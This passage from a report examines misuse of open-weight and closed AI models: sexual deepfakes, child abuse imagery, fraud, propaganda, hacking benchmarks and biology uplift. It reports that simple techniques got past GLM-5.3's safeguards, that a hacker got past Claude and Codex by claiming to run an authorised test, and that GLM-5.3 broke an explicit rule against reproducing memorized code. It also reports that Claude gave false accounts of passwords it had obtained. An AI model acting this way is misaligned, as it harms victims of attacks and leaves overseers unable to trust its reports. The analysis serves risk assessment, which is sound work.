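Hugging Face's Spaces let people run models online without downloading them. AI Forensics' *Unmoderated by Design* (2026) found that 73% of the requests it monitored on Spaces were sexual and that 83% of those sought to undress or otherwise sexualise a person, so about 61% of all monitored requests had that aim. Engadget's *Hugging Face reportedly plagued with AI models generating adult deepfakes* reports that when AI Forensics tested the most popular image-editing Spaces with an AI-made picture of a woman, seven of nine undressed her. A hosted page can filter requests just as a closed service can, so the openness of the models does not fully explain these results.

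### Child abuse imagery

The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British organisation that works to find and remove child sexual abuse material online, identified 6,310 illegal AI-made images in the first half of 2026. It had found roughly 4,500 in all of 2025, according to bdnews24's *AI-generated child sexual abuse images in first half of 2026* (2026). The monthly average therefore almost tripled. Pandey (2026) reports in *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%* that girls appeared in 98% of the images for which analysts recorded age and gender.

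The number of videos rose even faster, from 13 in 2024 to 3,443 in 2025. IWF's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material (CSAM)* names open-source video models as a possible cause, because several came out in 2025 and offenders started using them immediately. Analysts can rarely tell from an image or video which model made it, so this explanation rests mainly on what they have seen offenders use and discuss.

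Analysts examined each image in these counts, but the counts are a poor measure of how much material exists because, as the IWF acknowledges, they depend on where its analysts look and what the public reports. AI-made images also remain a small part of the abuse material the IWF deals with each year.

The evidence is mixed on how much skill offenders still need. IWF's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse* (2026) warns that single applications now do what used to take several tools and some expertise. But IWF analysts also find that many of the most realistic images come from people with powerful hardware and methods that take months to master. Easier tools have probably brought in new offenders without replacing the skilled ones.

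Children in the United Kingdom can report sexual images of themselves to a service called Report Remove. They reported more faked images in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025, when they reported 397. Analysts confirmed that 268 of the reports from the first half of 2026 involved illegal material, compared with 221 in 2025. The CADE Project's *Reports of fake sexual images involving children rise in the UK* notes that some of these fakes may come from ordinary image editing.

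### Grok

One of the largest known surges of sexualised images came from a closed service. In late 2025, users of the social network X began asking the account of Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, to undress people in photographs, and Grok posted the results publicly. *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026), an article in The New York Times, reports that Grok posted more than 4.4 million images of all kinds between 31 December and 8 January, up from 311,762 in the previous nine days.

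Those totals are counts from a company that collects posts on X. The numbers of sexualised images are estimates:

| | The New York Times | Center for Countering Digital Hate |
|---|---|---|
| Images examined | 525,000 | 20,000, chosen at random |
| Method | Two AI models, with some results checked by hand | Share of the sample, scaled up to all images |
| What it counted | Sexualised images of women | Sexualised images of women, men and children |
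| Share | At least 41% | About 65% |
| Estimated total | 1.8 million | Just over 3 million |

The Center, a campaign group that studies online abuse, also counted people in swimwear as sexualised. It found 101 sexualised images of children in its sample and estimated a total of more than 23,000. With so few images in the sample, chance alone could make the true number about a fifth higher or lower. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) describes this as at least 23,000 images of child sexual abuse material, but the figure is an estimate, and the Center's definition is broader than the legal one the IWF uses. The two organisations' figures are therefore not comparable.

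Grok's users needed no add-on or training to make pictures, and every picture had an audience on X. For comparison, one of the largest forums for sexual deepfakes (realistic AI-made imitations of real people) held 43,000 videos at its peak in 2023.

On 8 January X limited image-making to paying users, which greatly reduced the number of images, and the following week it barred requests for real people in revealing clothing. No one could have imposed such limits on the add-ons people had already downloaded from Civitai. But X acted only after Grok had posted millions of images, and two weeks after the first restriction Grok's own app and website still let users make sexual images in private. According to internal documents that Vergnolle cites, Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025.

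Some services that appear to use closed models may run open ones. Researchers at Cornell and Georgetown tested 155 face-swapping apps from Apple's and Google's stores and found that 109 could make nude deepfakes, according to beSpacific's *Most faceswap apps in Apple and Google stores* (2026). A company can run such an app on a downloaded model, and its customers could not tell.

### LAION-5B and the models trained on it

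A public dataset can also contribute to this harm. LAION-5B, from the German non-profit LAION, worked like the LAION-400M dataset described earlier but had about 5.8 billion image links. Developers used parts of it to train Stable Diffusion. In December 2023, *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models* (Thiel, 2023) showed that some of the links led to known images of child sexual abuse.

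Thiel, who worked at the Stanford Internet Observatory, mostly compared digital fingerprints of the pictures with those in child-protection databases. The researchers did not view the abuse images, and the Canadian Centre for Child Protection confirmed matches where it could. The researchers found more than 3,000 suspected images, about a third of which were confirmed, according to 404 Media's *Massive AI Dataset Back Online After Being ‘Cleaned’*. LAION had filtered the links before publishing them but had missed the ones to these images.

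LAION withdrew the dataset on 19 December 2023 and reissued it on 30 August 2024 (LAION, 2024). Before reissuing it, LAION checked the dataset against more than 16 million fingerprints from the IWF and the Canadian centre, as well as Thiel's own list, and removed 2,236 links. It considers this an upper limit on the number that led to abuse images, since many links were probably dead by then. LAION could run the check without opening any links because it had recorded fingerprints of all its pictures in early 2023, after Carlini and colleagues warned that someone could poison the dataset.

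However, LAION could not clean other people's copies. It urged them to delete the old version or remove the suspect links, but could not make them do so. No central authority holds the pictures in such a dataset, according to the Stanford Internet Observatory's *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse*.

The models were even harder to fix, because deleting a link does not change the weights of a model already trained on the image. The Stanford report recommended that people stop distributing models trained on LAION-5B "where feasible". Runway, which had worked on Stable Diffusion, removed version 1.5 from Hugging Face in 2024, according to PetaPixel's *Major AI Image Dataset is Back Online After Being Pulled Over CSAM* (2024). But when Hawkins and colleagues published their study in 2025, people were still downloading that version from Hugging Face more than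 three million times a month, presumably from copies that others had uploaded.

It is unclear how much the abuse images contributed to these models' ability to generate such material. The images made up a tiny share of the dataset, and an image model can combine things it learned from separate pictures. Retraining on the cleaned dataset would therefore remove the influence of the known images but might not remove the ability.

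Thiel could examine LAION-5B only because it was public. Vergnolle mentions accusations that xAI trained Grok on abuse material too, but outsiders cannot check because the training data is private.

### Voice and video fraud

Voice cloning works much like the imitation of faces. A model trained on many speakers has learned what human voices have in common, so it can imitate a new voice from a short recording. There is much less evidence about the role of openness in voice cloning than in face imitation, because fraud victims seldom find out which model the swindler used.

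In the best-known case, an employee of the engineering company Arup in Hong Kong joined a video meeting in early 2024 with faked versions of the company's finance chief and several colleagues. The employee made 15 transfers totalling HK$200 million, or about $25 million. Hong Kong police said the fraudsters had prepared the video in advance from recordings available online. The amount lost is known, but nobody has publicly identified the software used.

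Totals for this kind of fraud are less reliable. The US Federal Trade Commission recorded $2.95 billion in losses to impostors in 2024, but that includes impostors who don't use AI. The consulting firm Deloitte forecast in 2024 that generative AI could raise fraud losses in the United States from $12.3 billion in 2023 to $40 billion in 2027. The 2023 figure is close to the $12.5 billion that the FBI recorded for all internet crime that year, so the forecast should not be read as an estimate of losses to deepfakes.

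Scammers can also clone voices with closed services. Consumer Reports tested six commercial voice-cloning products in 2025 and found that four had no effective check that the speaker had consented. Withholding the weights of voice models would do little to reduce fraud while such products remain on sale.

### Political and extremist propaganda

Political propaganda offers a clearer comparison because one Russian network has used both kinds of model. In *Generative propaganda*, Wack, Ehrett and colleagues (2025) studied a website with ties to Russia that posed as an American news outlet. In September 2023, the site began using OpenAI's closed GPT-3 to rewrite articles. It then published more articles on a wider range of subjects, and readers in a survey experiment found the new articles as persuasive as the old ones.

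According to the security company Recorded Future, by September 2025 the network behind the site was running its own altered versions of Meta's open-weight Llama 3 and had set up at least 200 new websites since March. The network could already mass-produce articles with a closed model, but with open weights it no longer depended on a company that could ban it. The number of websites does not show how many people read them.

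Where investigators have measured the reach of AI-assisted propaganda, it has often been small. In May 2024 OpenAI reported that it had banned accounts run by five covert campaigns from Russia, China, Iran and Israel. None scored above two on a scale from one to six for how far a campaign spreads. OpenAI has an interest in finding that its products did little damage, but it also has the records needed to find such campaigns. No company has equivalent records for models that people run themselves, so propaganda made with closed models is probably over-represented among known cases.

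A closed service also produced one of the best-documented political deepfakes. Two days before New Hampshire's primary election in January 2024, voters received calls in which an imitation of President Joe Biden's voice urged them not to vote. State officials estimated the number of calls at 5,000 to 25,000. The man who made the recording for a political consultant said he had used ElevenLabs's hosted voice service. The government fined the consultant $6 million. Nobody has shown how many people stayed home because of the calls.

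Extremists have adopted similar tools. After gunmen attacked a concert hall near Moscow in March 2024, supporters of the Islamic State group circulated video bulletins with an AI-generated newsreader. It is not publicly known which software they used or how many people the bulletins persuaded. Such groups have usually preferred cheap tools that need little skill, which describes a hosted app better than a large model they would have to install and run. But people who expect the police to watch them may prefer a downloaded model, because no company records what they ask it.

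## What has wider access done to hacking?

Because developers cannot see what people do with downloaded models, most of the evidence about open-weight models and hacking comes from tests in which researchers have a model attack practice targets. The recorded break-ins mostly involved closed models, so neither the tests nor the real cases are enough on their own.

### How far open-weight models trail

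The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) published the most direct comparison, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, in July 2026. It compares two open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, with older closed models on two kinds of work.

The first kind consists of 70 short tasks that each call for a particular skill, such as breaking a cipher or working out what a program does without its source code. AISI sorted the tasks by the experience a person would need:

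- 18 tasks for people with a technical background but little knowledge of security
- 25 tasks for people with one to three years in security
- 19 tasks for people with three to ten years
- 8 tasks for people with more than ten years

Each model had five attempts at each task. At all four levels, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which came out four months before it. DeepSeek V4 Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

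The second kind of work is a long attack on a simulated company network of about 20 computers. The model has to complete 32 steps in order, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. Over ten attempts, GLM-5.2 got about as far on average as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. DeepSeek V4 Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been among the best closed models at hacking.

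AISI concludes that open-weight models trail closed ones by four to seven months at hacking. Its unpublished tests of open-weight models from January to September 2025 had found a lag of six to ten months. CAISI judged GLM-5.2's hacking ability similar to Opus 4.6's, which supports the shorter end of the new range. The evidence that the lag has shrunk is weaker than the evidence that it exists, because the 2026 figure is based on two models.

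It is also unclear why the lag was longer on the network attack. A model may stall because it lacks the skill for the next step or because it loses track of a long task, and AISI could not tell which. AISI considers the network results weaker evidence because it has far fewer simulated networks than short tasks.

### What an attempt costs

AISI allowed each model 100 million tokens per attempt at the network attack and estimated the cost from the developers' advertised prices. The last column is calculated from AISI's figures.

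| Model | Access | Cost of one attempt | Full attempts for $1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6 | Closed | about $85 | 11 |
| GLM-5.2 | Open-weight | $46 | 21 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Open-weight | $1.19 | 840 |

100 million input tokens for DeepSeek V4 Pro would cost $174 at the price CAISI listed in May. The attempt probably costs so much less because an agent resends the growing record of its work to the model at every step, and companies charge very little for text the model has recently processed.

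Low prices help an attacker only if each attempt has some chance of success. If DeepSeek V4 Pro had a 1% chance of completing the attack, 840 independent attempts would almost certainly include a success. If it always got stuck at the same step, 840 attempts would get no further than one. Hundreds of failed attempts on a real company would also probably attract attention.

A fairer cost comparison between two models uses only tasks that both solved every time. On those tasks, GLM-5.2 cost $6.12 per task, compared with $15.17 for Opus 4.6. DeepSeek V4 Pro cost $0.28, while Opus 4.5 cost $12.50, about 45 times as much. An open-weight model can therefore save an attacker a lot of money on routine work within its ability.

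As in the test of Kimi K3, AISI's simulated networks have no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. They also have no defensive software, and the attacker starts with a way in. However, AISI made no special effort to get the best performance from the open-weight models, so it probably underestimated them slightly.

In April 2026 two closed models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, showed some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had measured. AISI warned that its comparison could not be used to predict whether open-weight models would repeat those jumps. Z.ai's next model provided a partial answer a few weeks later.

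### GLM-5.3 and its delayed weights

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026 but held back the weights for two weeks to test and strengthen its safeguards. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* reports that it gave selected security partners access in the meantime. An AI governance researcher told Baptista and Chen that, as far as he knew, no Chinese laboratory had publicly given safety as the reason for such a delay before.

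KIberblick's *GLM-5.3* (2026) reports that Z.ai calls its model's hacking ability "emergent" in the model card, the developer's own description of the model, and says the ability developed faster than expected. That can be only part of the explanation, since Axios reports that Z.ai had specifically trained the model to find security flaws by letting it practise.

An exploit is code that uses a flaw in a program to take some control of it. Z.ai's GLM-5.3 improved much more at writing exploits than at finding flaws. By Z.ai's figures, its score for finding known flaws rose from 77.2% for GLM-5.2 to 84.5%, slightly above the closed models Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Its score on ExploitBench, a test of writing exploits, rose from 24.4% to 54.4%, but was still below both. It was also well behind Anthropic's Mythos 5 at building exploits, according to eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals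 Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* (2026).

eWeek also reports that GLM-5.3 uses the same base model as GLM-5.2, which came out in June. If so, Z.ai more than doubled the exploit score in two months through further training alone. Another well-funded group might be able to do something similar with published weights.

Z.ai had added systems to screen risky requests and monitor the model's work, and had trained the model to reject malicious tasks. Of these safeguards, only the training was built into the weights that Z.ai published on 28 August.

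### Government tests of GLM-5.3

On 17 September CAISI published its own assessment and found that GLM-5.3 was the most capable open-weight model at hacking. Like Z.ai, CAISI used ExploitBench, which consists of 41 known flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. The model submits code, and a program runs the code and awards up to 16 points for how much control it achieves.

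Japan's AI Safety Institute ran the same benchmark and published its results on 30 October. They appear in 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026), a Japanese news report. The Kimi K3 score comes from NIST, CAISI's parent agency.

| Model | Tester | Average score out of 16 |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | Japan's AI Safety Institute | 3.37 |
| Kimi K3 | CAISI | about 5.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Japan's AI Safety Institute | 5.22 |
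| GLM-5.3 | Japan's AI Safety Institute | 8.34 |
| GLM-5.3 | Z.ai | about 8.7 |
| GLM-5.3 | CAISI | about 9.8 |

CAISI's figure for GLM-5.3 is higher at least partly because CAISI gave the model three attempts at each task and kept the best, while the Japanese institute gave it one. Z.ai also combined several results for each task, according to its model card, *GLM-5.3*. Allowing for these differences, the Chinese developer and two foreign governments got similar results, which makes the scores more credible than Z.ai's figures alone.

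The Japanese institute nearly reached the opposite conclusion. In its first test, GLM-5.3 scored 0.61, less than its predecessor. The model had never submitted any code for grading in 32 of the 41 tasks, according to the logs. The institute changed three settings that govern how the test software passes the model its instructions and its own earlier reasoning, and the score rose to 8.34. It could not say which change mattered most. A low score can therefore mean that the testers set the model up badly, and attackers can keep trying other settings. The institute kept the score for Opus 4.8 that it had first published on 2 October, so that model might also do better under different conditions.

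GLM-5.3 reached the highest level of control in eight of the 41 tasks, and in seven of those it could run arbitrary code. Opus 4.8 reached that level once and GLM-5.2 never did. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that in an earlier joint test by the US and UK governments, Kimi K3 produced no complete exploit for any of the 41 flaws, while the leading closed models averaged 20. The tests differed in detail, but they suggest that GLM-5.3 could produce complete exploits when earlier open-weight models could not, and that the best closed models could do so more often.

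The test runs V8 by itself, so these results do not show that GLM-5.3 can break into someone's computer through Chrome. An attacker would also have to escape the browser's sandbox, an isolated area that confines web pages. All 41 flaws were already public, so the model may have seen explanations, fixes or even exploits for them in training.

The whole test cost the Japanese institute an estimated $679, or about $17 a task. GLM-5.3 used the most tokens of the three models to reach the test's first level, but this cost only $3.70 on average, compared with $7.26 for Opus 4.8.

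### Anthropic's assessment

Anthropic's *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 29 September 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 produced working browser exploits in 50 of 410 attempts, compared with 56 for Claude Mythos Preview. A difference that small could easily be due to chance.

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April and restricted it to trusted defenders because it could build exploits. By the end of August, less than five months later, anyone could download a model with much the same ability. That lag is within AISI's range of four to seven months, so it did not grow after the jump in April, at least for this skill.

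Fasano and colleagues also found that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards 64% to 100% of the time, depending on the simulated test. The same techniques never worked on the Claude models they tested with safeguards in place. They conclude that GLM-5.3 significantly increases the hacking ability available to malicious people, though they accept that defenders can use it too.

Anthropic sells closed models that compete with GLM-5.3, so it benefits if customers and governments consider open-weight models dangerous. Its findings about the model's ability don't rest on its word alone, because CAISI and the Japanese institute found much the same. Its comparison of safeguards deserves more caution, because Anthropic chose the techniques and had the opportunity to prepare its own models against them. GLM-5.3's safeguards are still plausibly weak, since the security company Irregular later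 gave the model 13 attack scenarios and it refused none.

### Rule-breaking in Irregular's tests

Irregular's scenarios draw on real incidents and require a model to choose a route into a simulated network, carry out steps that depend on one another, and recover from failures. GLM-5.3 completed three of the 13 scenarios at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an open-weight model. GLM-5.3 still trailed the leading models, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026).

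In *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*, Pogorelec (2026) reports that Irregular had seen similar progress in closed models starting with GPT-5.2 in December 2025. By that measure, GLM-5.3 was about eight months behind, a longer lag than it had at writing exploits. AISI likewise found that GLM-5.2 came closer to the closed models on short tasks than on a long attack.

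In other tests, Irregular planted flaws in open-source programs and asked GLM-5.3 to find them. Irregular reviewed a set of successful runs and found that code memorized from training had helped the model in roughly 80% of them. A model that has memorized the original program can spot what someone has changed without working out why the change is dangerous. Irregular had not forbidden this and had seen closed models do it too. In separate tests, Irregular explicitly forbade reproducing code from memory, but GLM-5.3 repeatedly did so anyway and used the code to reach correct answers.

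Because models use remembered code in such tests, the results may overstate how well a model finds unknown flaws. There is some evidence that Z.ai's models can find these too. The company says they have found more than 2,400 flaws, including some in the Linux kernel, and has set up a public site to disclose them.

A hacker may not care how a model gets its answer, but may care a great deal if an agent ignores an instruction to stay away from a certain machine. GLM-5.3's tendency to break rules is also a reason for companies that use it in their own work to limit what it can reach.

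### What hackers have done with AI

AI companies publish reports on hackers they find using their models. The cases below come from Anthropic's reports from August and November 2025, OpenAI's report from October 2025 and Google's report from November 2025.

| Operation | Reported by | Model | What the model did | What people did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extortion of at least 17 organisations | Anthropic | Claude, closed | Searched for weak points, helped steal passwords and data, wrote ransom notes | One criminal set the goals and directed the work |
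| Espionage against about 30 organisations | Anthropic | Claude, closed | An estimated 80% to 90% of the work | A Chinese state-sponsored group chose the targets and approved the main steps |
| Writing malware | OpenAI | ChatGPT's models, closed | Wrote and corrected pieces of code, but refused openly malicious requests | Russian-speaking criminals assembled the pieces |
| Theft of documents in Ukraine | Google | Qwen, open-weight | Wrote commands for collecting files | Russian military hackers wrote the malware and delivered it |

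The espionage campaign probably comes closest to what AISI's network simulation is meant to measure. Claude carried out long stretches of it without help, but only a few of the roughly 30 attacks succeeded. Some of the passwords it reported obtaining did not work, so people had to check its claims. The group also relied mainly on open-source tools that security testers use, so public access contributed to the campaign even though the model was closed.

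The malware in the Russian operation sent requests to Qwen, an open-weight model, through Hugging Face's interface. The hackers therefore gave up the secrecy of running the model themselves, and Hugging Face could have blocked the requests. Google said this was the first malware it had seen query a language model during a live operation. The commands the model produced were simple, and a competent programmer could have written them in advance.

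OpenAI concluded in its October report that hackers were mostly using its models to speed up familiar methods. As of February 2026, Google had not seen government hackers achieve a breakthrough with AI, and in June researchers told Axios that AI-made malware found in real use was still weak. These judgements predate GLM-5.3, and people still disagree about whether the harm that experts predicted has arrived.

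Evidence of attacks with open models is growing but lacks detail. In August 2026 researchers at the company Dream found that someone had used open-source AI agents in an automated attack on Taiwan's government, Axios reports. Open-source agents can run on closed models, so the attackers may not have used an open model. The Japanese institute also mentions a report of attackers who installed an open-weight model on cloud computers they had hijacked, according to 日本時事新聞. That would let them avoid both hardware costs and monitoring by the model's developer.

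### A lone hacker and 14 companies

The most detailed account of an ordinary criminal comes from OALABS, a group of security researchers. A friend of theirs found that someone had broken into his server and was using it to attack others, so he copied the intruder's files before cleaning the machine. *Captured Logs Reveal Hackers Using Claude and Codex to Breach Companies* analyses more than 1,000 AI agent sessions from those files, along with evidence of break-ins at 14 or more companies.

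Both agents ran on closed models. The hacker mostly used Anthropic's Claude Code with Opus 4.5, but also OpenAI's Codex with a version of GPT-5.2. He often gave only vague instructions. Claude then researched which of a company's services were exposed to the internet, looked for flaws, wrote exploits, checked that they worked and collected data. It also ranked the victims by how much ransom they might pay.

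The hacker did not seem very skilled. Uren notes in *Open Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* that the hacker edited his CV on the compromised server, which revealed his name and that he lived in Addis Ababa. He may not be typical, because researchers are less likely to get hold of a careful hacker's files.

The models' safeguards hardly hindered the hacker. In more than 1,000 sessions, Claude flagged nine violations of its rules and Codex flagged one. He presented the work as an authorised security test, and repeated this more firmly when a model objected. Security testers do the same things with a client's permission, so a model may be unable to tell the difference from the conversation alone. OALABS warns that stricter refusals would mainly obstruct legitimate testers. An AI developer that verifies its customers has more information, but verification might also have failed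 here, because the hacker was using a copy of Claude he had taken from a software developer's server in February 2026.

This case is consistent with Anthropic's statement that simple techniques failed against its safeguarded models, because the hacker used an older model and Anthropic has since strengthened its safeguards.

Uren argues that the same hacker could now automate as much of the work with Qwen 3.6, an open-weight model run locally, though nobody has tested this directly. AISI's results support the argument better for GLM-5.2 than for Qwen 3.6. GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5 in the simulated network and outperformed it on short tasks. An open-weight model about as capable as the one the hacker mainly used has therefore been available since June 2026.

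In *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, Saxe thinks that open-weight models matter more to criminals than the best closed ones. Organised cybercrime already has specialists who break in, sell access and move money. He thinks none of these tasks alone holds it back, and that it would gain most from a private assistant that can help with many of them. If criminals move to open-weight models, investigators will have to rely more on seized or abandoned computers, as OALABS did.

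Cost and setup work may slow the move. KIberblick puts the minimum memory for GLM-5.3 at 217 gigabytes. That would take three H100 chips, which would cost about $8 an hour at the October rental price. An organised group could easily afford that, but a beginner would also have to set up the model and agent software. The hacker in Addis Ababa avoided that work by copying somebody else's Claude installation.

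## Do open biological data and software make biological harm easier?

Someone who wants to cause harm with biology needs a laboratory, materials and practical skill as well as good advice, which is probably one reason there are so few confirmed incidents to study. A hacker, by contrast, can test an attack within minutes and try again if it fails. But the possible harm from biology is much larger, because a disease can spread far beyond its first victims. Defences are also slower, since a new vaccine takes months to develop, test and produce, while a software company can send out a fix overnight.

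AI companies have reported most of the few known cases of worrying use. In September 2026, Anthropic described five cases in which scientists had used Claude for research that could have supported biological weapons development (Gounder, 2026, *Anthropic report*). This doesn't establish that any of the scientists meant harm. Anthropic blocked these conversations, but similar use of a downloaded model would probably go unnoticed.

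Wider access could also cause unintentional harm. GovAI's *A Biosafety Agenda for AI-Bio Governance* notes that laboratory accidents are more frequent than misuse, though usually less severe. It predicts that AI will draw hobbyists and poorly funded laboratories that lack safety training into biological work.

### Chat models and specialised models

Two kinds of AI system matter here. General chat models, such as Claude or GLM-5.2, can explain a method, suggest what went wrong with an experiment and summarise research. Specialised biological models, which are trained on biological data instead of ordinary text, predict or design genes and proteins. A beginner can talk to a chat model, but usually needs some training to use a specialised model or judge its output.

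Much of the data and software used in biology is public. Anyone can download gene sequences from GenBank and protein structures from the Protein Data Bank. The Arc Institute in California trained its Evo 2 model on about 9 trillion letters of DNA, according to Igiogbe's *How much of a reality is AI-enabled biology?* (2026). The developers published the model's weights, code and training data. The company behind ESM3, a protein model, published the weights of a small version but let people use the largest version only through an interface. Good data are scarce in many other areas of biology, according to *Importance of Data in AI-Enabled Biological Models* (2026), a commentary on a report by the US National Academies.

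Researchers at the Arc Institute used models from the Evo family to design complete genomes for viruses that infect only bacteria. Sixteen of the designs worked, and IBTimes UK's *AI Creates 16 Brand-New Viral Genomes Never Seen in Nature* (2026) reported the result when *Science* published it in August. In *Did AI synthesize novel viruses?* (2026), the blogger eukaryote, who has studied such viruses, is less impressed. Eukaryote compares the work to training a language model further on 15,000 poems, including 134 copies of "The Rime of the Ancient Mariner", then asking it for a poem with the same plot and opening line. The output would show that the model can reproduce that poem, but not that it can write a new one. Igiogbe similarly distinguishes producing a design that works from understanding why it works. Even so, eukaryote would like researchers to stop this line of work before the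 models get better.

### Do chat models help beginners?

Researchers call the extra ability that someone gets from a model "uplift". They measure it by comparing people who can use AI models with people who have only the internet.

In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) tested 57 people with little or no experience of complex biological experiments. The participants answered written questions or solved problems on a computer, with up to 13 hours for the longest tasks. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) had 153 beginners work in a laboratory, randomly assigning them to use AI models or the internet alone. Over eight weeks, the beginners attempted five tasks that together represent the work of making a virus, using a harmless virus. They got safety training but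 no instruction in the methods, and the staff who judged the results did not know who had used AI.

| | Zhang and colleagues | Hong and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Setting | Written and computer tasks | Laboratory |
| Participants | 57 | 153 (77 with AI, 76 without) |
| Main measure | Share of answers that were correct | Share of people who completed the three core tasks |
| Internet only | about 5% | 6.6% (5 people) |
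| With AI models | over 17% | 5.2% (4 people) |
| Estimated effect | Odds of a correct answer 4.16 times as high | Chance of success 0.79 times as high |
| 95% interval | 2.63 to 6.87 | 0.24 to 2.62 |

AI clearly helped beginners on the written tests. Zhang and colleagues describe the beginners with AI as 4.16 times more accurate, but that figure is an odds ratio, and accuracy rose about 3.4-fold. Beginners with AI also beat experts on three of the four tests that experts had taken. That comparison may favor the beginners, who had ample time, while the experts had 15 to 30 minutes a question and no AI. The models alone often did better than beginners using them.

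The laboratory trial found no significant difference, but the models may still have helped. Only nine people completed the core tasks, so the interval runs from a large reduction in success to more than two and a half times the rate without AI. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. At the rates they observed, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

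Other measures from the trial suggest a modest benefit. In the basic task of keeping cells alive and growing, 68.8% of participants with AI succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the others. The difference narrowly missed the usual standard for statistical significance, but met it among people who attended nearly every session. The share of participants who reached a given stage was also higher in the AI group for 21 of the 22 stages that the researchers tracked. Hong and colleagues combined all the tasks in one statistical model and estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a range of 0.74 to 2.62. They added this analysis after low completion rates had weakened their original one, so it deserves less weight than a planned analysis would.

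Forecasters had expected a bigger effect. Before the results came out, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 30 people with strong forecasting records, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists for *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*. Hong and colleagues cite forecasts of 12% without AI and 27% with it.

### Why written tests and laboratory results differ

METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI models, points out that in early 2025 OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities. These questions already contain much of the expertise, because a specialist has noticed the problem and described it in the right terms. A beginner in the lab may not know that anything has gone wrong, or may accept a wrong answer because it sounds plausible.

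Mistakes also matter more in practical work than on a test. If a model gives correct advice 90% of the time, it would score 90% on a test, but someone who needed ten correct pieces of advice in a row would get them only 35% of the time (0.9 to the power of 10). Retrying helps only if the person can tell which step failed.

Some skills are hard to convey in words. Both groups in the laboratory trial named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model. Participants may also have used the models badly, since 40% of the AI group never uploaded a picture to one. However, people who used the models more did not do better at growing cells, so more practice may not have helped much.

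Lack of manual skill cannot explain the whole result, though. A later reanalysis by SecureBio, which studies biological risk, and the research institute RAND found that the models often gave wrong advice, and that models from 2026 no longer make several of those mistakes (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026, *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*). A new trial might therefore find more uplift, but better advice is not yet evidence that novices would succeed more often in the lab.

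Both studies used closed models, so they measured the effect of openness only indirectly. Hong and colleagues ran their models without the filters that normally block dangerous biology questions, so in that respect the models resembled downloaded ones. If open-weight models trail closed ones by less than a year, people can now download models about as capable as those in that trial. Zhang and colleagues left the ordinary safeguards on, but 89.6% of participants with AI gave no sign of trouble getting past them. This suggests that a beginner would gain less from switching to an open-weight model than the difference in safeguards would imply, at least if closed models still let through as much as they did in 2025.

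Neither study covered trained biologists, who can spot a bad answer and already have the manual skills. Hong and colleagues also warn against treating their result as the worst case. OpenAI tried to estimate the worst case for its open-weight gpt-oss models by training them for harmful work.

### Filtering what a chat model learns

Filtering a subject out of the training data seems to protect an open-weight model better than trained refusals or unlearning. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues tested this in *Deep Ignorance* (2025) by training language models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some on filtered text and some on unfiltered text.

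A program first searched every document for terms linked to dangerous biology. The strictest version discarded every document that contained at least two of the terms. A milder version passed some of these documents to a small AI classifier and kept the ones classified as harmless. O'Brien and colleagues then tested the models on questions about related but harmless biology because they did not want to create a dangerous test.

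On the harder form of the test, which gives no list of answers to choose from, the filtered models did no better than chance. They scored about as well as the unfiltered model on general knowledge and common sense. The researchers then tried to restore the missing knowledge by fine-tuning the filtered models on 300 million tokens of relevant scientific text. The models still resisted, by this measure more than ten times as long as models with the best earlier protections. Fine-tuning on ordinary encyclopedia articles quickly undid one of those earlier protections but did not weaken the protection from filtering.

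Filtering used less than 1% of the computing power needed for training, or about 2,900 hours on H100 chips, which would cost roughly $8,000 at the October 2026 price. The bigger drawback is the loss of harmless text. The strictest filter removed 8.4% of documents from the main training data and 9.4% from a later stage, and many of these must have been harmless. Standard tests showed no damage, but a model might still be worse at some legitimate biology that those tests don't cover.

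A filtered model can still use facts that someone supplies. When O'Brien and colleagues included a passage containing the answer with each question, the filtered models answered well. The same would happen if an agent found the passage through a web search. A second safeguard, which disrupts how the model processes text on the filtered subject, reduced this problem. However, none of the defences worked against fine-tuning and supplied facts together. O'Brien and colleagues note that a model adds little when people could look up the answer themselves. But a more capable model might add more, by combining facts from many documents in ways a beginner could not.

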